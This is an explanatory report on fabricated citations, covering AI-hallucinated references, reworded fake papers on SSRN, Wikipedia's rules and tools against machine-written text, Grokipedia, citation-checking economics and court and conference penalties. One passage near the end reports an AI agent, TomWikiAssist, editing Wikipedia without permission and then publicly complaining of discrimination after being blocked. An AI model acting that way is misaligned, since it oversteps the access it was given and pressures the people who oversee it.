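Phantom references are older than language models. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) traced "The art of writing a scientific article" (Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, 2000), a phantom reference from the publisher Elsevier's instructions to authors. Kroonenberg noticed it because a colleague had almost the same name as the first author, but he could not find the article. The closest real journal had a slightly different title and had started only in 2002, while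 the reference gave volume 163.

Elsevier made up the Van der Geer reference to show authors how to format a citation. By October 2017, Web of Science listed 398 citations to it. Nearly 90% were in conference papers, most of them in Elsevier's own Procedia series. Harzing read 12 of the most-cited of these papers and found that the reference was usually the first or last item in the list. She traced this to a template that conference organisers gave to authors, which ended with the reference as an example. Some authors had typed their own paper into the template and forgotten to delete the example.

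In eight of the 12 papers, though, the text cited the phantom to support a specific statement on subjects far from scientific writing, such as semiconductors and blood pressure. Harzing suspects that numbered references and faulty typesetting software caused these citations. If so, the phantom may have replaced a genuine source, leaving readers unable to find that source and check the statement.

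A more recent phantom reference probably owes more to AI. In December 2025 Ben Williamson, who edits an education journal, received a manuscript that cited him for a 2021 article he had never written, "Education governance and datafication". In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes searching for the title and finding a second version of the reference, dated 2022, with a different journal and Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. The two have written together, but they did not write this article. Such attributions are typical. Zhao and colleagues found that the real researchers named in fabricated references tend to have published more, and to be cited more often, than usual.

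The joint version had 43 citations in Google Scholar when Tay examined it. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so a person may have made the original mistake. But those papers came from very poor journals, and Tay does not trust the dates.

Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* summarises a study which found that this phantom's many variants recombine real authors, journals, dates and keywords in predictable ways. The study drew on 137 papers and also examined ten AI-written essays on the subject. In the essays, 9.2% of the references were hallucinated, and one exactly matched the most common version of the phantom. An index that treats repetition as evidence could therefore be misled, because two authors who cite the same unknown title may have copied it from each other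 or asked similar models similar questions.

### Generated papers with genuine identifiers

A deposit requirement keeps out works that do not exist, but not papers that a language model wrote. Once someone uploads such a paper and the server gives it an identifier, its title and authors match the record exactly, because the uploader supplied both. The identifier shows only that someone registered a document, not that the authors are real or that anyone did the research.

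Elle O'Brien, a data scientist at the University of Michigan, found one of these papers through an alert that someone had cited her. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* reports that it was a reworded copy of a preprint she had written with two colleagues. Its six authors did not exist, though three had the same affiliations as O'Brien and her colleagues. The paper was on SSRN, and many of its references had nothing to do with the text.

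One of those irrelevant papers led O'Brien's co-author Grischa Liebel to 15 fakes on SSRN that cited it. He identified the originals by searching for unusual technical terms that a model would probably keep when rephrasing a paper. The researchers who gained most from the citations deny any involvement and say they reported the papers themselves. SSRN has since removed all 15.

Retraction Watch does not report whether the fakes had DOIs. But SSRN assigns them, and Zhao and colleagues collected records for more than 400,000 of its manuscripts through Crossref, so a fake on the server can have a valid DOI. A reworded copy could do harm even if its findings were true, because someone pooling studies for a meta-analysis might count the original and the copy as two independent results.

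Whole journals can be fake too. Richardson (2025) traced a group of articles that cited the same paper on remote heart-rate monitoring to two journals. The journals' websites were similar and seemed to run on the same system. Google Scholar and PhilPapers, an index of philosophy, listed the articles, but no other service indexed the journals. Google Scholar lets any author upload papers, even without a scientific affiliation, so an entry there is weak evidence of who wrote or reviewed a paper.

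### What later models learn from the record

Developers train language models on much of the same open-access literature that now contains fabricated references. *GhostCite* (2026) warns that future models may reproduce these references, amplifying the errors from one generation to the next. Zhao and colleagues predict the same loop, but neither paper shows a model that learned a fabricated reference this way.

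The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which does not describe a real technique, has already spread in a similar way. It seems to have originated when a computer read straight across two columns of a scanned 1950s paper, and it later appeared in new scientific articles. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* reports that Claude 3.5, an older Anthropic model, also produced it. The model probably learned the phrase from a freely available collection of text that many companies use for training. Researchers at Queensland University of Technology call such errors "digital fossils".

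Tay doubts that phantom references persist in models in the same way, because each one is such a tiny fraction of the training text. Niimi's test gives this view some support, since GPT-4.1 reliably reproduced the details only of papers with more than about 1,000 citations, and the Williamson and Piattoeva phantom had 43. The Van der Geer reference, with 398 citations in Web of Science and many more in Google Scholar, would be a better candidate for persistence. Tay suggests testing whether models produce well-known old phantoms more often than chance would predict, but nobody seems to have done this.

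Once published, a fabricated citation can reach new authors much faster through a search engine than through model training. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, using GPT-5.2 Instant, a model now about a year old, to find the Williamson and Piattoeva paper. It answered that the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal that only cited it. An author who trusted that answer and cited the paper would have added another such page to later search results.

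People often connect this loop with model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a series of models, each on text written by the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and the output eventually became nonsense. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that this result depends on discarding the human text. When they kept the original data and added each generation's output to it, the models' errors stayed within a limit. This is closer to how developers build training sets, since old books and papers remain available.

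We can't learn much about citations from either result. Fabricated references are a fraction of a percent of most reference lists, far too few to cause model collapse. A model that works well in general can still repeat an invented paper, as Claude 3.5 repeated an invented technique.

### Admission rules and the origin of each entry

The simplest control is to create an entry only when someone has deposited a record or the index has found the actual work. That would exclude both phantoms above. Generated papers need a different check that examines the text when it arrives. This check is harder to get right, since the 15 reworded papers appeared on SSRN even though it has plagiarism-detection software.

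An index that keeps unmatched references can at least show where each entry came from. Tay proposes warnings or marks of origin on Google Scholar's citation-only entries. The entry for the phantom could then read "known only from 43 reference lists; no copy found". A checking program could use the same information to count the work as not found. It could still send a genuine print-only book to a person for review, because the book's entry would remain in the index.

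AI research tools can avoid inventing references by using a clean register, and Tay describes one method. Every passage in the database has a code, and the model receives the passages it needs with their codes. When the model writes a sentence, it adds only the code of the passage it relied on. An ordinary program then checks that the code was among those supplied and replaces it with the full reference from the database. The model never writes an author's name or a title, so it cannot invent one. It can still misreport what the passage says, and if the database contains a generated paper, the method will reproduce its reference like any other.

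### Keeping a list of known fabrications

A register could also record fabrications already exposed, so that anyone who looks one up gets a warning instead of a blank. Courts have begun to do this without planning to. The appendix in *Shahid* lists invented cases by name, and Lexis's new labels will describe what is wrong with each suspect citation. Science has PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers. Naddaf and Quill report that the neuroscientist Michał Wójcik has used it to flag more than 500 papers with references whose DOIs were broken or did not match. Authors can then correct their papers. After Guillaume Cabanac reported the dental article that had garbled his preprint, the journal fixed the reference within about two months.

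Such a list can catch only repeats. It would have stopped the forty-third citation of the nonexistent Williamson and Piattoeva work but not the first, and most fabricated references may never appear twice. A list could also exploit patterns in what models invent. İlter found the same two invented co-authors on two different false entries in one survey paper. But a list of suspicious names would eventually include a real person's name.

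Mistakes on the list would do lasting damage. İlter's first audit labelled 939 references as phantoms, but none was a fabrication. If a register had imported them, every later reader would have seen hundreds of genuine papers listed as nonexistent. A safer list would include only fabrications that a person had confirmed, and each entry would give the date, the evidence and a way to appeal.

Publishing a fake to expose it can also spread it. Westlaw and Lexis made a judge's warning searchable as case law overnight. Castel notes that, in the same case, the lawyers defending Mata's lawyers mistakenly listed three of the fake cases in their brief's table of authorities, the list of sources a brief relies on, and had to file a correction. A model with search access could make the same mistake with a public list of fakes if it picked up the titles but not the heading that identifies them as fake.

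Publicly exposing a fake reference can also help. In Tay's tests, the paid version of ChatGPT sometimes identified the Williamson and Piattoeva paper as fake because it had found a social media post in which the supposed authors disowned it, but the answer varied with the prompt. A register could reduce the risk by keeping its list off the open web and answering only people or programs that submit a particular citation. Anyone who submitted a fake reference would already have it, and would learn only that it is fake. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a list prevents more false citations than it causes.

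## How encyclopedias check machine-written text

Almost anyone can change a Wikipedia article, and the change usually appears as soon as the editor saves it. Other volunteers check it afterwards, if at all, whereas a register can refuse an entry until someone deposits the work it describes. Wikipedia also claims no authority of its own, so an article's reliability depends on how well its sentences match its sources, and language models often write sentences that don't match the sources they cite.

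### From insertion to removal

Under Wikipedia's verifiability rule, a reader must be able to check that the material in an article comes from a reliable published source. An editor's personal knowledge doesn't count, even if it is true. Quotations need a citation, and so does any statement that another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge. Whoever adds or restores a statement has to supply the source, so an editor who removes an unsourced sentence doesn't have to show that it is false.

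When someone saves an edit, software checks it against filters that can log it, warn the editor or block it. Volunteers who watch recent changes may then look at it. A volunteer who doubts a sentence can tag it "citation needed", or "failed verification" if they have read the cited source and it doesn't support the sentence. Readers can see these tags, which sometimes stay for years. Editors who disagree argue on the article's talk page, and if nobody produces a source that supports the sentence, someone deletes it. The page history keeps earlier versions, so a mistaken removal is easy to undo.

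Editors have three ways to remove a whole page. An administrator can delete it without discussion if it meets one of the "speedy deletion" criteria. An editor can propose deletion, which goes ahead if nobody objects within a week. Otherwise, the page stays up during a public discussion, which also takes about a week.

The Wikipedia article on the beetle *Estola albosignata* shows how much work it can take to check one doubtful passage. A Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026), *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, describes AI-written paragraphs in it that cited German and French sources. The sources were real, so a lookup would have confirmed that they existed, but they were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism. Somebody had to read the German and French sources to find this out.

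### Rules against generated text

Editors used to judge newcomers partly by their writing. If it was coherent and showed some familiarity with the subject, the contribution was probably worth keeping. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026) reports that Sage Ross, a longtime editor, thinks chatbots have made this signal useless. Ross is the chief technology officer of Wiki Education, a nonprofit that brings students and academics to Wikipedia.

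In 2023 volunteers founded WikiProject AI Cleanup to find and repair machine-written text. According to 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes*, the founders had noticed unnatural prose in articles and got their first set of catchphrases to search for by reproducing the style with ChatGPT. Their list of signs has since grown to include overuse of "moreover", promotional adjectives such as "breathtaking", curly quotation marks, and leftover remarks from the chatbot to its user.

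The list is advice, not policy, because people write this way too. Under the project's guide, volunteers should start with a suspicious sentence, check whether the citation supports it, and then look at the same editor's other recent additions. Princeton researchers estimated that AI had helped create about 5% of some 3,000 new English articles from August 2024.

English Wikipedia has added most of its formal defences since August 2025:

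| Date | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Speedy deletion criterion G15 | An administrator may delete an unreviewed machine-written page without discussion |
| 5 December 2025 | Filter for generated text | Software logs edits that look machine-written |
| 20 March 2026 | Guideline on language models | Editors may not use them to write or rewrite articles, with two exceptions |
| By June 2026 | Presumptive removal | Editors may undo the work of a known AI user without reviewing each edit |
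| 16 September 2026 | Filter for AI-sourced citations | Software logs references that probably came from an AI tool |
| 24 September 2026 | Paste check | The editing page warns anyone who pastes text containing a chatbot's metadata |

The paste check reached all the other language editions on 8 October. It can't detect generated text that someone has retyped or stripped of its metadata.

One editor explained in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* why Wikipedia needed the first measure, G15. Bogus content can be generated quickly, which is a problem unless it can be deleted just as quickly. G15 covers only pages with signs that any reasonable human reviewer would have removed. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, by carwilb, quotes the three kinds: messages intended for the chatbot's user, "implausible non-existent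 references" and nonsensical citations. A high score from an AI detector is not a valid reason for speedy deletion.

Until March 2026, Wikipedia's only guideline dedicated to language models prohibited editors from using them to generate new articles "from scratch" (*WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*). It did not cover machine-written additions to existing articles. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, notes that many editors had seen the guideline as a placeholder.

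Wikipedia's new guideline prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Editors may still ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use one to translate articles. The vote was 40 to 2, according to Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles*, though other reports give 44 to 2. In 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, an editor said that volunteers were "being overwhelmed" by reports about language models.

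The exception for translation has already caused trouble. The Open Knowledge Association, a nonprofit, paid contractors to translate articles and told them to paste the text into chatbots. Wikipedia's editors found that some translations had swapped one source for another or added sentences with no source. Others contained paragraphs whose sources were about something else.

German Wikipedia adopted a comprehensive ban in February 2026 with almost two-thirds of the vote, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. This ban, too, exempts machine translation. A Ukrainian Wikipedia rule from May lets editors translate with a model only if they know both languages and check the result carefully. It also lets them use a model to search for sources, according to InternetUA's *Українська Вікіпедія заборонила писати статті за допомогою ШІ* (2026). On Chinese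 Wikipedia, 林 found a clean-up project in which some pages were still placeholders.

### Real sources, unsupported sentences

Wiki Education ran 3,078 articles from its own programs through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which flagged 178 of them. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that only 7% of the flagged articles, about a dozen, had fake sources. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning they cited real sources that did not contain the information.

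An existence check and G15's test for nonexistent references would therefore both have missed most of the bad articles. Ross told the panel that current models can state accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but that AI "usually completely breaks down" when it must match each statement to the source that contains it. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, said every flagged text from his students had failed verification in some way.

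These figures come from writers in a supervised program, who may not be typical of new editors. The figures also exclude any machine-written text that Pangram missed. False alarms seem less of a concern, since Pangram flagged no student work from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

Misused real sources take a long time to find, because a chatbot can produce twenty cited sentences in a few seconds and a volunteer then has to read the sources. Wikipedia's *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* lets anyone revert a person's edits to existing pages without reviewing each one, once editors have established that the person has a history of using AI. Pages that are almost entirely that person's work can go through a special deletion process. This shifts the work of checking to editors who want the text back. They must review it before restoring it, and the page suggests checking that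 the sources are reliable and support the content.

The rule will remove some accurate sentences along with the bad ones. Wikipedia's existing burden of proof justifies the rule, because the person who wants a statement in an article must show that a source supports it.

### Bots and source-checking tools

Volunteers also run bots, programs that make routine edits and need approval before they start. RetractionBot adds a notice to a reference when a journal has retracted the cited paper. Editors still have to decide what to do about the sentence that cites it.

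In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) matched lists of retractions to the edit histories of English Wikipedia and found 1,181 citations of retracted papers. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction, 20.1% afterwards without mentioning the retraction in the text, and 28.4% afterwards with a clear mention. Citations in the first two groups needed correction and stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years.

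That median overstates how long readers had no warning at all. The researchers counted a citation as corrected only if an editor had removed it or put a warning in the body of the article. They didn't count RetractionBot's notice in the reference list because readers rarely look at the references.

Wikipedia's editors also acknowledge retractions more often than scientists do. About 59% of the citations they added after a retraction mentioned it in the text (28.4 out of 48.5), compared with the 5.4% that Hsiao and Schneider found in biomedical articles. Part of the difference may arise because encyclopedias cover scandals, so editors often cite a paper because it was retracted.

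Editors corrected citations sooner if RetractionBot had flagged them. This is a correlation, but a causal link is plausible, because without a flag an editor has to learn of the retraction by chance. Editors were also quicker to correct citations of open-access papers and slower with papers that other scientists had cited often. Shi and colleagues suggest that editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative. By October 2024, the articles with unmarked citations had received over 250 million page views, though many readers probably never reached the sentence containing the citation.

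InternetArchiveBot repairs dead links by pointing them to saved copies in the Wayback Machine. The Internet Archive announced in 2018 that the bot and volunteers had repaired more than nine million links in 22 language editions. A saved copy lets later editors see the page roughly as it was when someone cited it. It doesn't show that the source is reliable, because the archive also saves articles from fake news sites.

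Neither bot can tell whether a source supports a sentence. The University of Edinburgh's *Wikipedia at 24* describes an early attempt to do this, a 2023 neural network called SIDE. It looked for citations that probably didn't support their sentences, then searched the web for better ones. Petroni and colleagues, who developed SIDE, found that for the tenth of citations it rated weakest, people preferred its suggested source to the existing one 70% of the time. SIDE is no longer current, and people can prefer a source without confirming that it contains the claim.

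A Wikipedia volunteer has built a newer AI tool that compares claims with their sources. Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of the clean-up project, says the tool still makes mistakes. Tests of support checking in law and science give reason to expect such mistakes.

### When the source copied the article

Verifiability fails if the outside source got its information from Wikipedia. In 2008 an American student added a joke to the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, saying it was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". British newspapers and a book from a university press repeated the name, as Eric Randall recounted in the *New Yorker* in 2014, and editors could then cite them for it, a problem known as circular sourcing. An editor who checks the newspaper will find the claim there, so the citation passes both an existence check and a support check.

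The coati joke needed human writers to copy it, but a generated news site can copy text without them. The journalist Jean-Marc Manach, of the French outlet Next, began receiving alerts in early 2024 about news sites whose reporters did not exist. He told The Media Online (2026) that some of the sites' articles were translations from outlets such as Politico and others were AI paraphrases of real journalists' work. Truong (2026) reports in *IA et faux médias* that Next had found 1,000 such sites in French by January 2025 and nearly 20,000 by November 2026.

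More than 30,000 references and footnotes in Wikipedia lead to 2,187 of these sites, according to LaLIST's *Billet : Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026), a notice from a French research-information service. Next identifies the sites by eye, and volunteers who checked an earlier list of just over 800 cited sites found no false positives.

A sentence that cites one of these sites may still be true. If the site paraphrased a real newspaper article, an editor can repair the citation by finding the original. If the site took its facts from Wikipedia, there is no original to find, and a circular citation has formed in minutes instead of years. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the 30,000 are of this kind.

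Next and Wikimédia France, which supports Wikipedia there, are running a clean-up this December that aims to cover 31 sites in 31 days. At that pace, all 2,187 would take six years, though the volunteers may well have started with the most-cited sites. The partners also plan to block new citations to such sites, which should help more in the long run.

Propaganda can enter by the same route. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* counts 922 Wikipedia articles in Russian, 580 in Ukrainian and 133 in English that cite the network's sites.

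Chatbots pick up new Wikipedia edits quickly, which Ross says has made even obscure articles worth manipulating. Generated text also passes from one editor to the next within Wikipedia. Some of the student work that Pangram flagged contained AI text that was already in the article before the student edited it.

### Grokipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by its language model Grok, in October 2025. An audit by the researcher Alexios Mantzarlis, cited in DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, found that most of Grokipedia's text is copied or lightly paraphrased from Wikipedia. A Wikipedia editor who cited one of those passages would in effect be citing Wikipedia.

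Grokipedia differs from Wikipedia mainly on controversial subjects. In *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study*, Yasseri similarly reports that many articles closely resemble their Wikipedia counterparts, but a substantial minority differ markedly in style, sourcing and political leaning.

About 6% of Grokipedia's citations, or 2.6 million, are to sources that Wikipedia's editors have classified as generally unreliable or deprecated. Among controversial pages, 85.3% of Grokipedia's cite at least one generally unreliable source, compared with 53% of Wikipedia's.

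The comparison by page can mislead because a page with more citations has more chances to include a bad one. If 6% of citations were bad and randomly distributed, 52% of pages with 12 citations would have at least one, as would 86% of pages with 32. A difference in citation count alone could produce a gap of that size. The audit also uses Wikipedia's list of unreliable sources, which people who think Wikipedia is biased will not accept. The figures show that Grokipedia uses sources Wikipedia's editors avoid, but they don't measure how often its sentences are wrong or supported by its citations.

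The two encyclopedias also differ in how they correct errors. A Wikipedia reader can usually fix a mistake directly, and anyone who reverses the fix has to argue for it in public. Grokipedia's readers can't edit articles, but by late 2025 they could propose changes, which Grok accepted or rejected. Grok therefore reviewed complaints about its own misreadings of sources, and models often repeat each other's mistakes and are even more likely to repeat their own. No study seems to have measured how long errors last on Grokipedia, so it can't be compared with the 3.68 years that Shi and colleagues found for retracted papers on Wikipedia.

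### How much should machines do?

The case for a machine-written encyclopedia is that a model can revise millions of articles without waiting for an interested volunteer, and could in principle apply a correction everywhere at once. UTS argues, however, that a shared commitment to open rules makes Wikipedia more accurate and less biased over time, and that AI can at best imitate that process. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, calls Grokipedia a "cartoon imitation" of an encyclopedia. He thinks human experts matter most on niche topics, where models make more things up (interview summarised in Bloomberg, 2026).

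Both arguments are about who should write. The case for machines is much stronger for checking, because there is more to check than volunteers ever will. Shi and colleagues count about 1.59 million scholarly papers among Wikipedia's sources. Reading the relevant passage in every paper would take 265,000 hours at ten minutes each, or more than 130 years of full-time work, and the papers are only part of what Wikipedia cites.

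A program that checked all those citations and wrongly flagged 5% of the good ones would give volunteers up to 80,000 false alarms. At ten minutes each, these would take about 13,000 hours to review, which 130 people could do by giving a hundred hours each. Access to the papers is a larger obstacle. The program that Mocan and colleagues tested found free full text for only 58% of references, and if Wikipedia's sources were similar, a checker would be unable to read about 670,000 of the papers.

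In *Why every Wikimedian should be a toolmaker*, Kranen (2026) recalls that the main designer of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, saw the match as a contest between a human performer and human toolmakers. On this view, volunteers who build a good checking tool are still doing the encyclopedia's work.

Similarly, Wales would not let AI edit articles directly because "you can't really trust it", but he thinks AI agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026). Wikipedia has already blocked one agent, TomWikiAssist, for editing without permission. The agent responded by publishing posts that complained of discrimination against AI.

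Wiki Education already works in roughly this way on a small scale. *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), its mid-year update, describes a program that sends participants' edits to Pangram and automatically emails anyone whose text it flags. The organisation uses the flag to decide which citations a person should read first, not as proof that a machine wrote the text.

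## Deciding who checks, when and at whose cost

On Wikipedia, a volunteer usually checks a sentence only after readers can see it. Courts and journals have several earlier chances to catch a false citation, starting when a chatbot writes it. The choice of when to check determines who does the work and who suffers if nobody does it.

### Six places to put a check

| Point | What a check there can catch | Main cost | Who pays |
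|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting tool | Invented sources, before anyone relies on them | Building the lookup and licensing a register | The provider and its customers |
| Author's sign-off | Invented, misreported and overturned sources | Minutes per citation, and access to the sources | The author or the client |
| Filing or submission | Invented sources and mismatched names | Software, and staff time on false alarms | The court or journal, and wrongly flagged authors |
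| Opponent or referee | Misreported sources too, if someone reads them | Hours of expert reading | The other side, or an unpaid referee |
| Decision | Bad sources the ruling would depend on | A judge's or editor's time | The public, and people waiting for their own cases |
| Publication | Whatever got past everyone else | Corrections, and work already spent on the document | Readers and anyone who relied on it |

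Authors can check most thoroughly because they know what each source is supposed to prove, but the check has to come after the last change to the text. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* describes a Louisiana lawyer whose clerk found fabricated quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. The judge then found seven quotations that were invented or misrepresented. The National Academies' staff made a similar mistake by adding references to their report after the citation check.

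Opposing lawyers have the strongest motive to check citations, because exposing a fake one discredits the other side and can also earn them money. Bloomberg Government reports that in Illinois, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that discovered their fake citations. But some proceedings have no active opponent, and a referee who looks up 50 references for a journal gets nothing for it.

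If nobody else checks a brief's citations, the judge has to. A federal judge in Texas received a brief that cited only one real case, which the other side had supplied, and she complained that her busy court had few resources for finding such errors. In New York, Judge Lee Dunst had to research how courts punish lawyers' misuse of AI when he should have been settling a routine procedural question.

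### Which citations are worth checking

A check is worth making if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its cost. If a share *b* of citations is fabricated, each undetected fake does harm *h*, and a check costs *c* and catches every fake, then checking a citation is worthwhile when *bh* > *c*.

Suppose a biomedical paper has 50 references and its conclusions depend on ten of them. Zhao and colleagues' estimate gives *b* = 0.27%. If a journal's assistant costs $60 an hour and takes two minutes to look up a reference, *c* = $2. Suppose also that an undetected fake among the ten costs later researchers $5,000 in wasted work, while one among the other 40 costs $100 in readers' time and a correction. The expected harm is 0.0027 × $5,000 = $13.50 for each of the ten references and 0.0027 × $100 = $0.27 for each of the others. The $2 check is therefore worth paying for only on the ten.

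Software can make the other 40 worth checking. A program with CiteAnchor's error rates would catch 81% of the fakes and flag about 2.1% of all references. If it costs one cent per reference to run, and a person needs five minutes ($5) to settle each flag, the average cost is about 11 cents per reference. It would prevent about 22 cents of harm per incidental reference. For the whole paper, the options compare as follows:

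| Policy | Cost | Expected harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check all 50 by hand | $100 | $146 | $46 |
| Check the ten load-bearing references by hand | $20 | $135 | $115 |
| Run the program on all 50 | $6 | $118 | $112 |
| Check the ten by hand and run the program on the rest | $25 | $144 | $119 |

The result depends on a low false-positive rate. Two of the free tools that Badalova and Mayr tested wrongly flagged about half the sound references. Resolving those flags would cost about $2.50 per reference, more than looking up every reference by hand.

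The dollar figures for harm are invented, but they show how the case for checking depends on the share of references that are fabricated. With these figures, an incidental reference is worth checking by hand once that share exceeds 2%, and a reference that the argument depends on is worth checking once it exceeds 0.04%. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.1 fabricated 6.57% of its case citations. A clerk with good reason to think a chatbot wrote a brief should therefore look up every case in it.

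The calculation assumes that somebody knows which ten references the paper's argument depends on. The author does, but an assistant would have to read the paper to find out. The calculation also combines costs and benefits that fall to different people. The journal pays the $20, while most of the $135 benefit goes to researchers who will never know that anyone checked. Courts and conferences try to correct this mismatch by penalising whoever submits a fake reference.

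### What courts require of the person who signs

Lawyers had to check their sources long before chatbots. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments rest on existing law or a serious case for changing it. Judge Castel used this rule to punish the lawyers in *Mata*.

Florida now has a more specific rule. Several of its judicial circuits had ordered filers to disclose their use of AI and certify that their filings were accurate, each in its own terms. Supreme Court of Florida, *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) replaced these orders on 28 May 2026. Since 15 June, anyone who signs a filing, including a litigant without a lawyer, represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited." A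 companion order forbids local courts to require disclosure of AI use, the opposite of the approach in Cherokee County, Georgia.

Signers vouch for the grounds of a document only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief", but the clause on authorities has no such qualification. A signer who sincerely believed an invented case was real would still breach that clause. The court need not impose a penalty, and must give the signer notice and a hearing before it does.

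The rule clearly requires a check that each cited case exists. It may also require a check that the case supports the point, but it doesn't define "accurately cited", so a lawyer might argue that a real case with the right volume and page complies even if it doesn't support the point. The rule doesn't mention overruled cases, so it requires no check on whether a case is still good law.

Florida's courts may respond to a breach by reprimanding the offender, holding them in contempt, striking the document, dismissing the proceedings, or ordering them to pay costs and fees. Actual penalties in American courts vary widely. In April 2025 Dunst put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. That December, a federal court in Oregon fined a lawyer $15,500, partly for not being candid or apologetic enough. The Louisiana lawyer who had trusted Claude's corrections was fined $1,000 in May 2026 and ordered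 to take a three-hour course. Soon afterwards a Mississippi judge fined four lawyers, from both sides of one case, a total of $8,000 and barred two of them from the district's court for two years.

Florida's courts have gone further in some cases since the new rule took effect. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports on a lawyer whose filings contained at least 46 hallucinations. Hill's *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says* (2026) reports that in November an appeals court banned a disbarred lawyer from filing documents on his own behalf in his case after he allegedly "flooded" the trial court with filings, many of them AI-generated.

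### What arXiv and the conferences do

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. His examples, quoted by 404 Media, include invented references and chatbot remarks meant for the user. After the year, according to Dietterich, arXiv will accept these authors' papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them first.

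arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder second stage to CERN Courier (2026). He said that arXiv requires prior peer review only in some cases, and typically lifts the condition after three papers. An algorithm looks for suspect submissions, and readers can report papers that it missed. arXiv usually holds all co-authors responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. It would not suspend a collaboration of thousands of physicists because one member posted a bad paper without clearance.

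In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin welcomes the policy because science has many rules and few ways to enforce them. She thinks it is aimed mainly at paper mills. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University doubts that arXiv can apply it consistently. Thousands of manuscripts a year may fall under the policy, and staff would have to judge each one and answer appeals. If arXiv punishes only a few, authors have little reason to change.

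Richardson's objection seems stronger, because Zhao and colleagues found that most affected papers on arXiv have only a few bad references in an otherwise sound list. Many of their authors are probably careless rather than fraudulent, so they far outnumber paper mills' customers. Sigurðsson says suspect submissions already put "a major strain" on staff and volunteer moderators. He adds that detection tools go out of date quickly because models improve and authors adapt.

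The organisers of the ACL conference checked much later in the process. They had already rejected submissions in which peer reviewers found many nonexistent references, but they ran the automated check only on the final versions of accepted papers, which no longer had to be anonymous. They then rejected more than 100 accepted papers, whether a person or a model had invented the references. Some authors may already have booked travel. If each paper had received three four-hour reviews, reviewers had spent about 1,200 hours on them. The organisers later required the papers to go through the normal resubmission process, so other reviewers may have to read them.

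ICLR treats invented references as a breach of its code of ethics and rejects without review the papers that contain them. NeurIPS was less decisive about the 53 accepted papers in which GPTZero later found invented references. The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) interprets the NeurIPS board's statement as uncertainty about what to do with them, and asks whether a conference should retract such papers or let authors correct them.

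EMNLP, which had the highest share of affected papers in Sakai and colleagues' audit, has moved the check to submission. GPTZero, which supplies the screening tool, says that the tool will check every reference and that senior members of the programme committee will verify those it flags. A paper may be rejected for one unverifiable reference, and all its authors may be barred from submitting to EMNLP in 2026 and 2027. Checking at submission saves the reviewers' time, but the committee has to check more papers, including many that the reviewers would have rejected anyway.

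These are conferences, whose organisers can change the rules every year. No journal publisher seems to have released error rates for its own screening tools, so it is hard to tell how much journals catch before publication.

### A nonexistent judgment in a decision to prosecute

A recent English case shows how a fabricated citation can go unnoticed by a professional and her superior despite a written policy. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, had charged a boy with raping his seven-year-old sister when he was 11. His solicitors asked the CPS to reconsider. On 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution, and her written reasons referred three times to a 2024 Court of Appeal judgment called *R v J*. The chief prosecutor for the area confirmed the decision six days later.

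The judgment the prosecutor cited, *R v J*, does not exist. The boy's lawyers found this out only after the CPS disclosed the written reasons on 7 October, less than two weeks before the High Court was to hear their challenge, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026). The prosecutor then said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision from 2009. The boy's lawyers replied that the principles she had drawn from *R v J* were not in *R v JTB* either.

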